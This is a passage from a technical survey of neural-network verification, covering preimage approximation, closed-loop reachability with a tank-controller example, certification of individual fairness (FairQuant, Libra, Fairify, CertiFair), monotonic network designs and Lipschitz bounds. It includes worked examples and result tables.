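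PREMAP2 repeats this process, each time splitting on a ReLU where the approximation misses the most, until it reaches a target coverage or runs out of time. For one advisory of a VCAS network, it covered about 96% of the preimage in 0.8 seconds. For another controller, dubinsrejoin, it had covered only 47% after ten minutes.

The inner approximation is proven, but these percentages are estimates from random samples. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) notes that deterministic methods generally have to estimate their coverage by sampling, because they have no theoretical bound for deciding when they have covered enough. With PREMAP2's default of 2,000 samples, the 90% confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

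Björklund and colleagues' experiments also show the limits of splitting only the inputs. They let a small patch of a traffic-sign image, from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, vary freely, and set a target of 90% coverage within ten minutes. A tool that splits only the inputs reached the target in 4% of the harder cases for a fully connected network and 5% for a convolutional one, compared with 79% and 68% for PREMAP2.

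### From single decisions to whole flights

The ACAS Xu properties concern one decision at a time. A network could advise a left turn at one moment and a right turn at the next, satisfying property 3 both times, while the aircraft continued towards the intruder. Ruling this out requires a model of how the aircraft move.

Reachability analysis uses such a model to follow a set of possible states through time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write each step as

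next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the current state, F describes how the system moves by itself, u(x) is the network's command, B gives the command's effect, ε is a disturbance from a fixed set, and δ is the length of a time step. Starting from a set of initial states, the verifier computes a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats this from each new set up to a chosen horizon. The system is safe up to that horizon if none of these sets includes an unsafe state.

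Consider a tank that overflows when its level x exceeds 1. Each minute, 0.1 flows in, give or take 0.02, and a controller with one ReLU drains max(0, x − 0.5). Suppose the level starts between 0.6 and 0.7. Whenever x is at least 0.5, the next level is

x + 0.1 + ε − (x − 0.5) = 0.6 + ε

The level therefore stays between 0.58 and 0.62 from the first minute on. Interval bounds that treat the level and the drainage as independent give a very different picture:

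| Minutes | Interval bounds on the level | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 to 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.34 to 0.84 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.08 to 0.96 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| 4 | −0.30 to 1.08 | 0.58 to 0.62 |

After four minutes, these bounds no longer rule out an overflow. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early attempts to combine networks with models of their environment often had large errors of this kind.

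Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, avoids the problem by joining all the time steps into a single graph, so its linear bounds track how each command depends on the state. Where the physics is curved, CLIPPER encloses it between flat surfaces, and it tightens loose bounds by splitting either the range of a state variable or a ReLU in the controller. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines this forward analysis with a backward one because the computation needed for reachability analysis, like that for a grid of boxes, rises steeply with the number of dimensions.

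The proof depends on the model as well as the network. The tank could still overflow if a storm raised the inflow sixfold or if the drain valve stuck shut. A proof over a fixed number of steps also guarantees nothing after the last step.

For some systems, a proof can hold for all future time. Any tank level between 0.5 and 0.8 leads to one between 0.58 and 0.62, so a level that starts in the first range always stays there. For more complex systems, researchers train a second network, called a safety certificate, to mark out a set of states with this property. The verifier must then prove, over the whole set, that every state leads to a state that is also in the set.

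The 2026 competition included 12 problems about such certificates, from a project called Cersyve. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* uses failed checks to improve the certificate. During training, its method maps whole regions where the certificate fails, instead of looking for single counterexamples.

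Reachability studies have also covered aircraft. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier work that proved collision-avoidance properties for HCAS and VCAS while accounting for the aircraft's motion. Those proofs apply to simplified open-source systems, whose input tables are up to 10,000 times smaller than those of the full ACAS X specifications.

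## Fairness checked across the whole input space

Individual fairness requires a network to give the same decision to any two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, race or age. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, define it at two levels. Let s be the protected attribute and x everything else on a person's form. The network is fair to one person (x, s) if changing s to any other value s′ leaves the decision unchanged. It is fair over the whole input space if this holds for everyone the form could describe:

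∀x, s, s′: class(f(x, s)) = class(f(x, s′))

This fairness property is relational, like global robustness, but a useful network can satisfy it without any exemption for low confidence. The chain of small steps that rules out literal global robustness doesn't exist here, because changing only a protected attribute never turns an applicant into one with different qualifications. The networks also have far fewer inputs than image classifiers, since the main datasets in this field describe each person with 6 to 20 attributes.

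### Thirty pairs of applicants

Kim and colleagues illustrate their method on a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, gender x₂ (0 for female, 1 for male) and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5. That makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs that differ only in gender. The network hires an applicant if this output is above 0:

0.2·max(0, 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃) − max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)

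The network outputs 0.12 (hire) for a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years' experience, but −0.48 (reject) for a man with the same record. Being male adds 0.1 to the output through the first unit but can subtract up to 0.7 through the second.

An ordinary robustness verifier can't check this property because it tries to prove that every input in a region gets the same answer. If the region is the whole input space, it has to prove that the network hires all 60 applicants or none of them. The network hires both the man and the woman with a score of 5 and five years' experience, and rejects both the man and the woman with a score of 1 and the same experience. It treats each pair fairly, but the robustness proof fails because the two pairs get different decisions.

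FairQuant, a tool by Kim and colleagues, bounds the output separately for women and men and compares the two ranges. If both ranges lie above 0 or both below it, every pair gets equal treatment. If one lies above 0 and the other below, every pair gets unequal treatment. Otherwise the result is undecided, and FairQuant splits the applicants into two smaller groups and repeats the check on each.

Over all 60 applicants, the output range is −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men, so FairQuant can't certify any pairs yet. It splits on the interview score because it estimates that the score influences the output more than experience does. For scores of 4 and 5, the range is 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. The network therefore hires everyone in this group, and FairQuant certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. It then separates a score of 3 from scores of 1 and 2, and certifies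 the 6 pairs with a score of 3, another 20%.

The network therefore treats at least 60% of the pairs fairly. The groups don't overlap, each proof covers every pair in its group, and undecided pairs count for nothing, so the total can't be too high. Groups in which every pair gets unequal treatment give a limit from the other side:

share proved fair ≤ true share treated fairly ≤ 1 − share proved unfair

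With only 30 pairs, we can also work out by hand that the true share is 24 pairs, or 80%. The other six all have interview scores of 1 or 2, and in each the network hires the woman and rejects the man. Further splitting would raise the proven share towards 80%.

### From 20 units to 10,000

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis et al., 2019) introduced an earlier tool, Libra. It divides the input space along the unprotected attributes until each piece either allows only one decision, and so is fair, or has few undecided ReLUs. It sets aside any piece that reaches a minimum size without meeting either condition. In the pieces with few undecided ReLUs, it works backwards from each decision to the inputs that lead to it, then checks whether the sets of inputs for different decisions overlap when the protected attribute is ignored.

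Suppose a network refuses loans above 10,000 to people over 60 and grants all other loans. Once Libra ignores age, both the refused and the granted requests include amounts above 10,000, so two people who ask for the same amount can get different decisions.

Libra's coverage fell quickly as networks grew. Urban and colleagues trained networks on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. On a 12-core computer, Libra covered 99.9% of the input space for a network of 20 hidden units in an hour and a half. In about ten hours, it covered 61% for 80 units and 24% for 320 units. For 1,280 units, it produced nothing in 13 hours.

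The size of the region mattered more than the size of the network. Urban and colleagues restricted the analysis to single white blue-collar workers in the private sector aged 53 or under, a region that takes up 0.009% of the input space. Libra covered 99.9% of that region in seven minutes, even on the network with 1,280 units.

Biswas and Rajan (2022) approached the problem more directly, by giving two copies of the network to a general-purpose logic solver. On its own, the solver settled only one of their 25 networks in 30 hours. Their tool, Fairify, first divides the input space into pieces and removes the units that provably stay at zero in each piece. This removed an average of 11% to 96% of the units, depending on the network.

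With these steps, Fairify settled 19 of the networks within 30 minutes each, and three more when Biswas and Rajan allowed an hour and used smaller pieces. It found a counterexample for each of the 22 and proved none of the networks fair. For one network that assesses credit risk, it proved 199 of the 201 pieces fair.

When a piece is still too hard to verify, Fairify also removes units that merely stayed at or near zero on 1,000 simulated inputs. This can change the network's decisions, so the resulting proof covers only the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers could deploy the reduced version instead.

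FairQuant is much faster because it uses bounds instead of a logic solver and splits the input space only where necessary. Kim and colleagues ran it on Fairify's 25 networks and seven others, some of them much larger. The datasets are Adult, Bank (who accepts a bank's marketing offer), German Credit (who is a credit risk) and Compas (who is likely to reoffend).

| Dataset and protected attribute | Attributes | Networks | Hidden units | Input space proved fair | Longest run |
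|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 16 | 8 | 18 to 300 | 83.7 to 96.4% | 71 s |
| German Credit, age | 20 | 5 | 9 to 124 | 32.7 to 99.8% | 32 s |
| Adult, gender | 13 | 12 | 10 to 200 | 19.1 to 91.1% | 8 min |
| Compas, race | 6 | 7 | 24 to 10,000 | 97.3 to 98.2% | 101 s |

The number of units does not predict difficulty well here. FairQuant settled the entire input space for all the Compas networks, including the one with 10,000 units, proving 2 to 3% of the space unfair and the rest fair. The lowest figure, 19.1%, came from an Adult network with 128 units. The Compas networks have only six attributes, and the computation needed to cover a space rises steeply with the number of inputs.

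The result also depends on how widely the unfairness is spread. After 15 splits, FairQuant starts searching each piece for counterexamples, and as soon as it finds one, it leaves the whole piece undecided. It found 71,012 counterexamples on that Adult network.

FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks, so none of them is fair over its whole input space. A yes-or-no answer would not have distinguished between them. Kim and colleagues also gave two merged copies of a network to the robustness verifier α,β-CROWN, which found counterexamples within seconds but then stopped, without showing how common they were.

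### Fair near the data, unfair elsewhere

A cheaper check would look only at people in a dataset and others similar to them. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, compared this local check with a global one. For the global check they fed a pair of people, x and x′, to a product network, the same two-copy construction that verifiers use for global robustness. Its final layer computes

|h(x) − h(x′)|

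where h is 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one. This layer needs only ReLUs, so fairness becomes an ordinary property of one larger network, whose output must be 0 for every pair of similar people. An existing complete verifier can check that.

Khedr and Shoukry also widened the definition of "similar". In this comparison, two people's numerical attributes, such as age and working hours, may differ by up to a threshold, with each attribute scaled to run from 0 to 1. They trained a network on the Adult data and reported these results:

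| Similarity threshold | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified local fairness | 89.25% | 100.00% | 81.42% | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| Certified global fairness | 6.56% | 65.98% | 6.40% | 57.39% | 66.35% |

The two percentages count different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much unfairness the local check misses. The local figure is the share of data points whose neighbourhoods contain no counterexample. For the global figure, Khedr and Shoukry divided the input space into one piece for each combination of categorical attributes, such as occupation and marital status, and calculated the share of pieces without a counterexample. A single unfair pair makes a whole piece fail. The comparison does show that a local check can miss unfairness entirely, because at a threshold of 0.03 every neighbourhood passed but about a third of the pieces failed.

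The pattern along each row is also odd. A larger threshold makes more people count as similar, which makes the test stricter, so the figures for a single network should never rise. If the numerical attributes can vary continuously, the global figure shouldn't depend on the threshold at all, because small steps in age and working hours connect everyone in a piece, as in the argument against literal global robustness. The piece can pass only if they all get the same decision. Something else must have affected the results, perhaps unfinished searches or separate networks for each threshold, but Khedr and Shoukry don't explain the pattern.

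Urban and colleagues give separate evidence that fair data don't guarantee a fair network. They copied the records of the largest age group in German Credit to every other age group, so that people who differed only in age always had the same label. They trained eight networks on this new dataset. For loans above €1,000, the networks treated people differently by age on a median of 6.7% of the input space, compared with 23.4% for networks trained on data with deliberately added age bias. Libra estimates these shares by drawing a box around each biased region, so they may be somewhat too high.

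### Training for fairness

Khedr and Shoukry also tried to train fairer networks by adding a penalty for unfairness. A local penalty is based on the worst prediction among people similar to each training example. A global penalty uses the product network to limit the difference between the two copies' outputs over the whole input space. The table shows the results when people count as similar only if they differ in nothing but the protected attribute. Law School is a dataset about who passes the US bar examination.

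| Dataset | Certified global fairness: no penalty | Local penalty | Global penalty | Accuracy: no penalty | Local penalty | Global penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.77% | 95.31% | 97.86% | 84.55% | 83.25% | 82.33% |
| German Credit | 14.81% | 82.71% | 92.59% | 75.30% | 69.66% | 72.66% |
| Compas | 47.22% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 68.30% | 63.82% | 65.08% |
| Law School | 34.16% | 86.45% | 70.10% | 87.60% | 86.69% | 84.90% |

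Both penalties helped a lot. The global penalty did better on Adult and German Credit, tied on Compas and did worse on Law School. The ranking was the same under the wider definition of similarity. Khedr and Shoukry suspect that their Law School network, with two layers of 20 units, was too small to be both accurate and fair.

The penalty may also be a cause. Khedr and Shoukry drop the condition that the two people are similar, to get a quantity that training can minimise. The global penalty can therefore reach zero only if the network gives everyone the same score. On Law School, under the wider definition, the penalty reduced the share of positive decisions from 21.5% to 9.1% and accuracy from 87.6% to 79.9%. Khedr and Shoukry report the share of positive decisions alongside fairness because a network that gives everyone the same decision is perfectly fair by every definition used here.

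Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to avoid having to verify the trained network. They start from a network with tiny random weights, whose output barely depends on its input, and use Fairify to prove that it is fair. For networks of 124 hidden units on six datasets, the proofs took between 2 and 38 minutes. The slowest covered all 16,000 pieces of the Adult input space. On a trained network of the same shape, Fairify had attempted only 14 pieces in half an hour.

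The training algorithm randomly replaces some people's protected attributes with other values. It sets the replacement probability so that any updates making the network depend on the attribute cancel out on average.

Zhang and Sun changed the protected attribute of every person in the test sets, covering nine combinations of dataset and attribute, and their models' decisions never changed. With ordinary training on the Law School dataset, the decision stayed the same for only 25.6% of people. Accuracy was on average 0.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, though on Compas it fell by almost five points. Training on Adult took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than ordinary training.

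Zhang and Sun describe their trained networks as proven fair over the whole input space, but their argument is weaker than a verifier's proof. Their theorem is that each update preserves fairness on average over random replacements, and they derive it by treating each step as vanishingly small. Real training takes thousands of larger steps, each based on a limited sample. Even a slight dependence on gender could change the decision for someone near the boundary. They ran the verifier only on the starting networks, so the direct evidence for the trained networks comes from people in the test sets.

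### Proxies, groups and real populations

A much simpler way to satisfy the definition is to leave the protected attribute out of the input. The network's output then can't depend on it, so no verifier is needed. Urban and colleagues give three reasons why this isn't enough. A credit network without race as an input can still use ZIP codes as a proxy for it. The network may also be less accurate for groups with few training examples. And some rules depend on the attribute, such as one that deliberately treats applicants above a certain age differently.

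The first reason also counts against fairness proofs. A proof that compares people of different races with the same ZIP code doesn't limit how ZIP codes affect the decision. Urban and colleagues reply that users can mark the ZIP code as sensitive too, and Libra will then compare people with different ZIP codes.

This works for proxies that someone has already identified, but it rules out every effect of the ZIP code on the decision, including any legitimate one. A proxy may also be spread over several attributes that look harmless individually. Urban and colleagues suggest that a causal model, which describes which attributes influence which, could guide the choice of sensitive inputs. The guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of that model.

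Individual fairness also differs from group fairness, which in its most common form requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. A hiring network that ignores gender and hires everyone with at least three years' experience is individually fair. But if 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have that much experience, it hires men at one and a half times the rate of women.

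Biswas and Rajan defend the focus on individuals by pointing out that equal group rates can hide discrimination. A network could reject ten women it would have hired if they were men, and ten men it would have hired if they were women, and the overall hiring rates could still match. Urban and colleagues call their property stronger than group fairness, but these two examples show that neither implies the other. Khedr and Shoukry leave open how their training affects group fairness.

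A separate difficulty in proving group fairness is that the rates it compares depend on who applies. According to Urban and colleagues, FairSquare, an earlier tool that gave definite guarantees of group fairness, could handle networks with at most two hidden units.

The percentages in fairness proofs have a similar problem, because FairQuant and Libra normally treat every possible person as equally likely, even though many of these combinations of attributes almost never occur. One of Fairify's counterexamples is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. For one credit network, the input space contains more than 435 trillion possible people, while its dataset describes 1,000.

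Real people may also be concentrated where the network is unfair. In the hiring example, all four pairs with an interview score of 1 and at most three years' experience get unequal treatment. If 70% of real applicants had such records, at least 70% would get a decision that depended on their gender. The proof that at least 60% of possible pairs get equal treatment would still be correct.

Kim and colleagues reply that their method extends easily to populations that aren't uniform, and Libra already accepts a probability distribution over inputs. The result then depends on how well that distribution matches the people who apply. Biswas and Rajan avoid the need for a distribution by letting users ask about a specific group, such as salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. A successful proof covers every member of that group, however many apply.

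## Monotonicity: built in or proved after training

A fairness proof shows that an input has no effect on a decision. For many other inputs an effect is fine as long as it goes in the right direction. More debt may make a loan applicant look riskier, for example, but should never make the applicant look safer. A network is monotonic in an input if its output never falls when that input rises and the others stay fixed. It is fully monotonic if this is true of every input, and partially monotonic if it is true of a chosen set:

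∀x, x′ ∈ I: x ≤ x′ on the chosen inputs and x = x′ on the rest ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

If the output should fall as an input rises, developers flip the sign of that input and use the same definition.

Credit scoring is the standard application. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, writes that a lender's validation team would reject a scorecard in which heavier use of credit lowered the estimated risk, however well it fitted the data. US supervisors expect risk models to be sound and explainable, and monotonicity is a common way to meet that expectation. Supervisors don't require monotonicity for every raw input, and lenders usually apply it to the summary features that enter the scorecard.

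### From slopes to a global property

Monotonicity is a relational property, but a verifier doesn't need two copies of the network to prove it. A differentiable function is monotonic in input i exactly when its slope in that direction, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is at least 0 at every point of the input space. If input i rises from a to b, the output changes by the sum of the slopes along the way:

f(…, b, …) − f(…, a, …) = ∫ₐᵇ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dxᵢ

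If no slope is negative, the sum can't be negative either. A ReLU network has no single slope at its kinks, but it is continuous and linear between them, so checking the slope on each linear piece is enough.

The small example network's two pieces are 2x₁, which has slopes 2 and 0, and x₁ + x₂, which has slopes 1 and 1. None of these slopes is negative, so the network is fully monotonic on the square.

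A slope describes the network only very close to a point, but together the slopes here establish a global property because the pieces cover the whole square. The proof also rules out faults like the pyramid that the local certificate missed earlier. As x₁ rises towards the pyramid's centre, the altered network's output has a slope of −9.

Checking only some of the slopes can miss violations of monotonicity. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Compas, a dataset about reoffending. Liu, Han and colleagues trained a network to give higher risk scores to people with more past offences, which the dataset splits into four counts. Around one person's record, changing any one count never moved the score the wrong way. But another record, with no count higher and everything else equal, got a higher score.

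### Two corners instead of a search

Once a network is proved monotonic, many other proofs take little computation. For inputs in a box with lower limits l and upper limits u, the output lies between f(l) and f(u), and the network produces both of these values. On the unit square, the small network gives f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 2, so two evaluations yield the exact range [0, 2]. Intervals gave [0, 3], and zonotopes gave [0, 2.5]. Two evaluations are enough however many inputs the network has.

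Evaluating a monotonic network at one point can also prove a property of a large region. Interval bounds needed four strips to prove that the small network accepts every input with x₁ of at least 0.6. Because the network is monotonic, its output over that region is lowest at the corner (0.6, 0), where it is 1.2, so this one evaluation proves the same result. If a network is only partially monotonic, a verifier can fix the monotonic inputs at their extremes but still has to search over the others.

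Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, extend the argument to functions that both rise and fall. Their network subtracts one monotonic subnetwork from another, f = p − q, which guarantees that

p(l) − q(u) ≤ f(x) ≤ p(u) − q(l)

for every x in the box. The bounds are valid but depend on how the network divides the function between p and q. Take a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. With p = x and q = 2·max(0, x − 1), the bounds are −2 and 2. With p = min(x, 1) and q = max(0, x − 1), they are −1 and 1. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width can never be less than the function's total rise and fall along an increasing path, which is 2 in this case. The true range, from 0 to 1, is out of reach.

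They therefore add the width of the bounds to the training loss. On eight-layer networks fitted to a simple one-input function, their bounds were about 5% wider than the range found by sampling. CROWN's were 26% wider and took 256 times as long, while α-CROWN's were only 0.2% wider but took about 20,600 times as long. Depth made a large difference, since in a separate test on two-layer networks their bounds were almost six times too wide, while zonotopes were within 8%. All the tests used small regression problems.

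### Non-negative weights and their limit

The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity is to allow no negative weights. Each unit then adds up non-negative multiples of its inputs and applies a non-decreasing function, so raising an input can't lower anything downstream. Training can proceed as usual if the network uses the absolute value of each stored weight. Interval bounds are exact for such a network because the interval calculation just evaluates the network at the lowest and highest corners of the input box.

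Non-negative weights make a network monotonic for all inputs, but a network can be monotonic without them. In the small network, x₂ has a weight of −1 in the difference unit max(0, x₁ − x₂). Whenever that unit is active, the sum unit is active too and adds +1 to the slope in x₂, so the total slope is 0. This cancellation depends on the input space. If x₂ could be negative, raising it from −1 to −0.5 with x₁ at 0.5 would lower the output from 1.5 to 1.

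With ordinary ReLUs, the restriction also excludes many useful functions. A ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as its input rises. Non-negative sums of convex functions are convex, and applying a ReLU to a convex function keeps it convex, so by induction over the layers the whole network is convex. It therefore can't represent diminishing returns, such as a credit limit that rises with income and then levels off.

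ReLU networks with non-negative weights can't represent some convex monotonic functions either. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that they can't even approximate the maximum of their inputs. The maximum of x₁ and x₂ has a kink along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, as does the small network. The two-corner argument shows why no ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute either function exactly. To create the kink, some unit's weighted sum would have to be zero along a stretch of the diagonal, say from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6). But that sum is itself monotonic, so if it is zero at both corners, it is zero throughout the square between them, and the unit creates no kink there.

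### Alternating two kinds of unit

*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) removes the limit by adding a second kind of unit. The reflected ReLU, min(0, z), leaves negative inputs unchanged and turns positive ones into zero. It never decreases as z increases, so it preserves monotonicity, and it can level off. For example, 1 + min(0, x − 1) rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1.

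Their theorem states that three hidden layers with non-negative weights can match any monotonic function at any finite set of points if the two kinds of unit alternate. Suppose the function has a different value at each point, and rank the points from the lowest value to the highest. A simple version of the construction goes layer by layer:

1. The first layer uses ordinary ReLUs, one for each pair of points. The higher-ranked point must exceed the other in at least one input, or the function wouldn't be monotonic. The unit compares that input with a threshold between the two, so it is 0 at the lower-ranked point and positive at the higher-ranked one.
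2. The second layer uses reflected ReLUs, one for each point. Each adds up the first-layer units that compare its point with higher-ranked ones, multiplies the total by a large number and subtracts 1. The result is −1 at its own point and 0 at every higher-ranked point.
3. The third layer goes back to ordinary ReLUs, again one for each point. Each adds 1 to the second-layer units of all lower-ranked points. The result is 1 at its own point and all higher-ranked ones, and 0 at all lower-ranked ones.
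4. The output starts from the lowest value. For each later point, it adds that point's third-layer unit multiplied by the increase over the previous value. These increases are positive, so no weight is negative, and at each point they add up to the right value.

A monotonic network can approximate a continuous monotonic function over a whole box by matching it at the points of a fine grid. Because both are monotonic, their values inside each grid cell lie between the values they share at the cell's lowest and highest corners, so they can't differ by more than the function changes between those corners. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the construction may need an enormous number of units. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find suitable weights.

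Sartor and colleagues also show that ordinary ReLUs are enough if all the weights are non-positive instead, because two sign changes turn ReLU(z) into its reflection, −ReLU(−z). These networks are hard to train because whole layers can start out stuck at zero. In their practical version, weights can have either sign. A positive weight multiplies ReLU(z), and a negative weight multiplies ReLU(−z), which never increases with z, so both products are non-decreasing in z.

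### Proof after training

The alternative is to train an ordinary network and then prove it monotonic. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that this check is co-NP-complete, the same worst-case difficulty as certifying robustness, and describes building monotonicity into the network as a reasonable option instead.

Liu and colleagues look for the lowest slope anywhere in the input space. In a network with one hidden layer, unit i contributes aᵢwᵢ to the slope when it is on and nothing when it is off, where wᵢ is the weight on the chosen input and aᵢ the weight on the unit's output. With a switch zᵢ that is 1 when the unit is on, the problem becomes

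minimise Σ aᵢwᵢzᵢ over all inputs x in I

which a mixed-integer solver can handle. For x₂ in the small network, the sum is z₁ − z₂. The sum unit is always on in the unit square, so the minimum is 1 − 1 = 0 and the proof succeeds. The solver can also stop early, as long as it has already shown that the minimum is not negative.

During training, Liu and colleagues penalise negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs, drawn afresh at each step. If the trained network fails the monotonicity check, they multiply the penalty by ten and retrain, repeating this until a network passes. In a deeper network, the slope involves products of switches along every path, and the check soon becomes too hard for the solver. They therefore divide the network into two-layer blocks and require every block to be monotonic. This is stricter than necessary, but a check with 100 units in a block's first layer took under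 four seconds on a 48-core computer.

On Compas, their network had 23,112 parameters and was 68.8% accurate, compared with 67.3% for a network of the same shape with non-negative weights. A deep lattice network, an earlier design that is monotonic by construction, had 31,403 parameters and was 67.9% accurate. Inspecting the signs of the weights wouldn't have proved the new networks monotonic. In one of them, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotonic input to the output had a negative product of weights. The other paths outweighed these.

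Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, correct the network's outputs instead of certifying the network. For example, a house-price model might predict a lower price for a house with four rooms than for an otherwise identical one with three. For each house, their tool COMET uses a solver to find the highest price the model predicts for any otherwise identical house with the same number of rooms or fewer, and returns that price. Adding a room only adds houses to the search, so the corrected price can't fall, and the corrected model is monotonic everywhere even though the network inside it is not.

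The drawback is that every prediction needs a solver. On a network with three layers of 12 units, each prediction took a few seconds. Finding the worst violation anywhere for a single input took 48 minutes, because the solver had to search over pairs.

COMET also retrains the network on the counterexamples it finds. Retraining removed an average of 62% of violations in the test data, so a guarantee still required the correction. Using both improved accuracy. On Boston house prices, with crime rate as the monotonic input, the mean squared error fell from 14.37 to 11.07.

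Networks that are monotonic by construction have since matched both methods. The table combines results from Sartor and colleagues with figures from the COMET paper, so small differences may reflect different test conditions. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, avoids the convexity problem because it levels off at both ends.

| Dataset | Measure | Liu and colleagues | COMET | Non-negative weights with sigmoids | Sartor and colleagues |
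|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Accuracy | 68.8% | – | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Loan defaults | Accuracy | 65.2% | – | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Blog comments | Error | 0.159 | – | 0.154 | 0.149 |
| Car fuel economy | Squared error | – | 8.81 | 10.31 | 7.34 |
| Heart disease | Accuracy | – | 86% | 89% | 94% |

The differences on Compas and loan defaults are tiny, but the newer networks need neither a proof after training nor a solver at prediction time. Tan adds that many lenders already get the same guarantee from boosted decision trees with a monotonic constraint on each feature. If each feature is itself monotonic in the raw data, so is the final score. In Tan's view, a new monotonic network should therefore be compared with those systems rather than with an unconstrained network.

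### Safety certificates for monotonic systems

Monotonicity is especially useful in proofs about systems that change over time. A system is monotonic if raising its state or the disturbance never lowers its next state. The tank with a one-ReLU controller is monotonic because its next level never falls when the current level or the inflow rises. From a level of 0.8 with the highest inflow, the next level is 0.62. Any lower level or inflow leads to a next level no higher than that, so this one calculation proves that a tank that starts at or below 0.8 never overflows.

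Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply the idea to systems with thousands of variables. They certify safety with a barrier certificate, a network B that is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones. The system must never leave the set of states where B is at or below some threshold δ.

Their main theorem concerns monotonic systems in which every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, as with traffic density or a drug's concentration. Such a system is safe if and only if a monotonic barrier certificate exists. The usual barrier argument shows that a certificate implies safety. For the converse, let B be low on every state at or below a reachable state, and high on all the rest. This B is monotonic by design. If the system is safe, no unsafe state can lie at or below a reachable one, because the reachable state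 would then be unsafe too.

Monotonicity also reduces the check to corners. Divide the states into boxes, let F give the next state under the highest disturbance, and let l and u be a box's lowest and highest corners. It is enough to show that

B(l) ≤ δ ⇒ B(F(u)) ≤ δ

for each box. If any state x in the box has B(x) ≤ δ, then B(l) ≤ δ as well, and the state that follows x is no higher than F(u). F can be a simulator whose equations nobody knows.

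Alavi and colleagues designed the Max-Monotone Network. One branch takes the largest of the inputs, and each of the others takes the largest of several sums with non-negative weights. Each branch then passes its value through a small monotonic network, and the full network outputs the lowest result. They prove that the network can approximate any continuous monotonic function with bounded slopes on the unit cube. It can also compute the largest input directly, which ReLU networks with non-negative weights can't do.

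On a population model with two variables, the new method took 5.2 seconds and 9 simulator samples. A method based on counterexamples took 47.5 seconds, and one based on limits on the system's sensitivity took 85.9 seconds and a million samples. With three variables, neither of these finished within 12 hours, while the new method handled 100 variables in about 10 seconds with 107 samples. The largest system was a power-grid model with 13,659 variables, for which the new method produced a controller and certificate in about 13 minutes. The architecture also mattered. With the same data and a 12-hour limit, neither a plain network with non-negative weights nor an older monotonic design could certify the two large systems on which the researchers compared them.

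Much of the gain over the rival methods comes from knowing in advance that the system is monotonic, which those methods don't assume. Alavi and colleagues base this assumption on physics or the system's structure, and their samples don't prove it. If the real system isn't monotonic, the certificate may be false. Training can also fail to find a certificate, and the number of boxes can be large, as in a two-variable traffic example that needed 103,000 boxes with only one-step lookahead.

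### Choosing the direction

A monotonic network can still be inaccurate or unfair. Monotonicity in income doesn't limit the effect of gender or ZIP code, and Sivaraman and colleagues warn that a corrected model can keep the biases of the original.

Someone also has to know whether the output should rise or fall as each constrained input increases. This is easy for debt, but nobody can say whether a brighter pixel should make a disease more likely. When Liu and colleagues classified chest X-rays, they constrained only the patient's age and number of follow-up examinations.

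A plausible monotonicity requirement may still be wrong over part of the range. Sivaraman and colleagues required the predicted risk of heart disease to rise with resting blood pressure, and their best ordinary network violated this for about 75% of test patients. The network may have fitted noise, or the requirement may have been too simple. Enforcing it left accuracy about the same, which doesn't show which explanation is right. A strict requirement can also exclude useful information. Tan leaves out the number of months since a borrower's last missed payment because it isn't monotonic in the borrower's past exposures, and accepts that this loses some predictive value.

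Monotonicity also does not limit how much the output can change. A credit score could satisfy every requirement above and still jump from the lowest value to the highest when an applicant's income rises by one dollar.

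## Limits on sensitivity built into the network

A small Lipschitz constant rules out sudden jumps like this one. It is a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input:

∀x, y ∈ I: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·‖x − y‖

A change of size ε to the input can therefore move the output by at most Kε, so the answer at x stays the same under any change smaller than the margin at x divided by K.

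For the small example network, K is 2 when distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate. At (0.8, 0.5) the output is 1.6 and the margin is 0.6, which gives a radius of 0.3, the largest that can be certified there.

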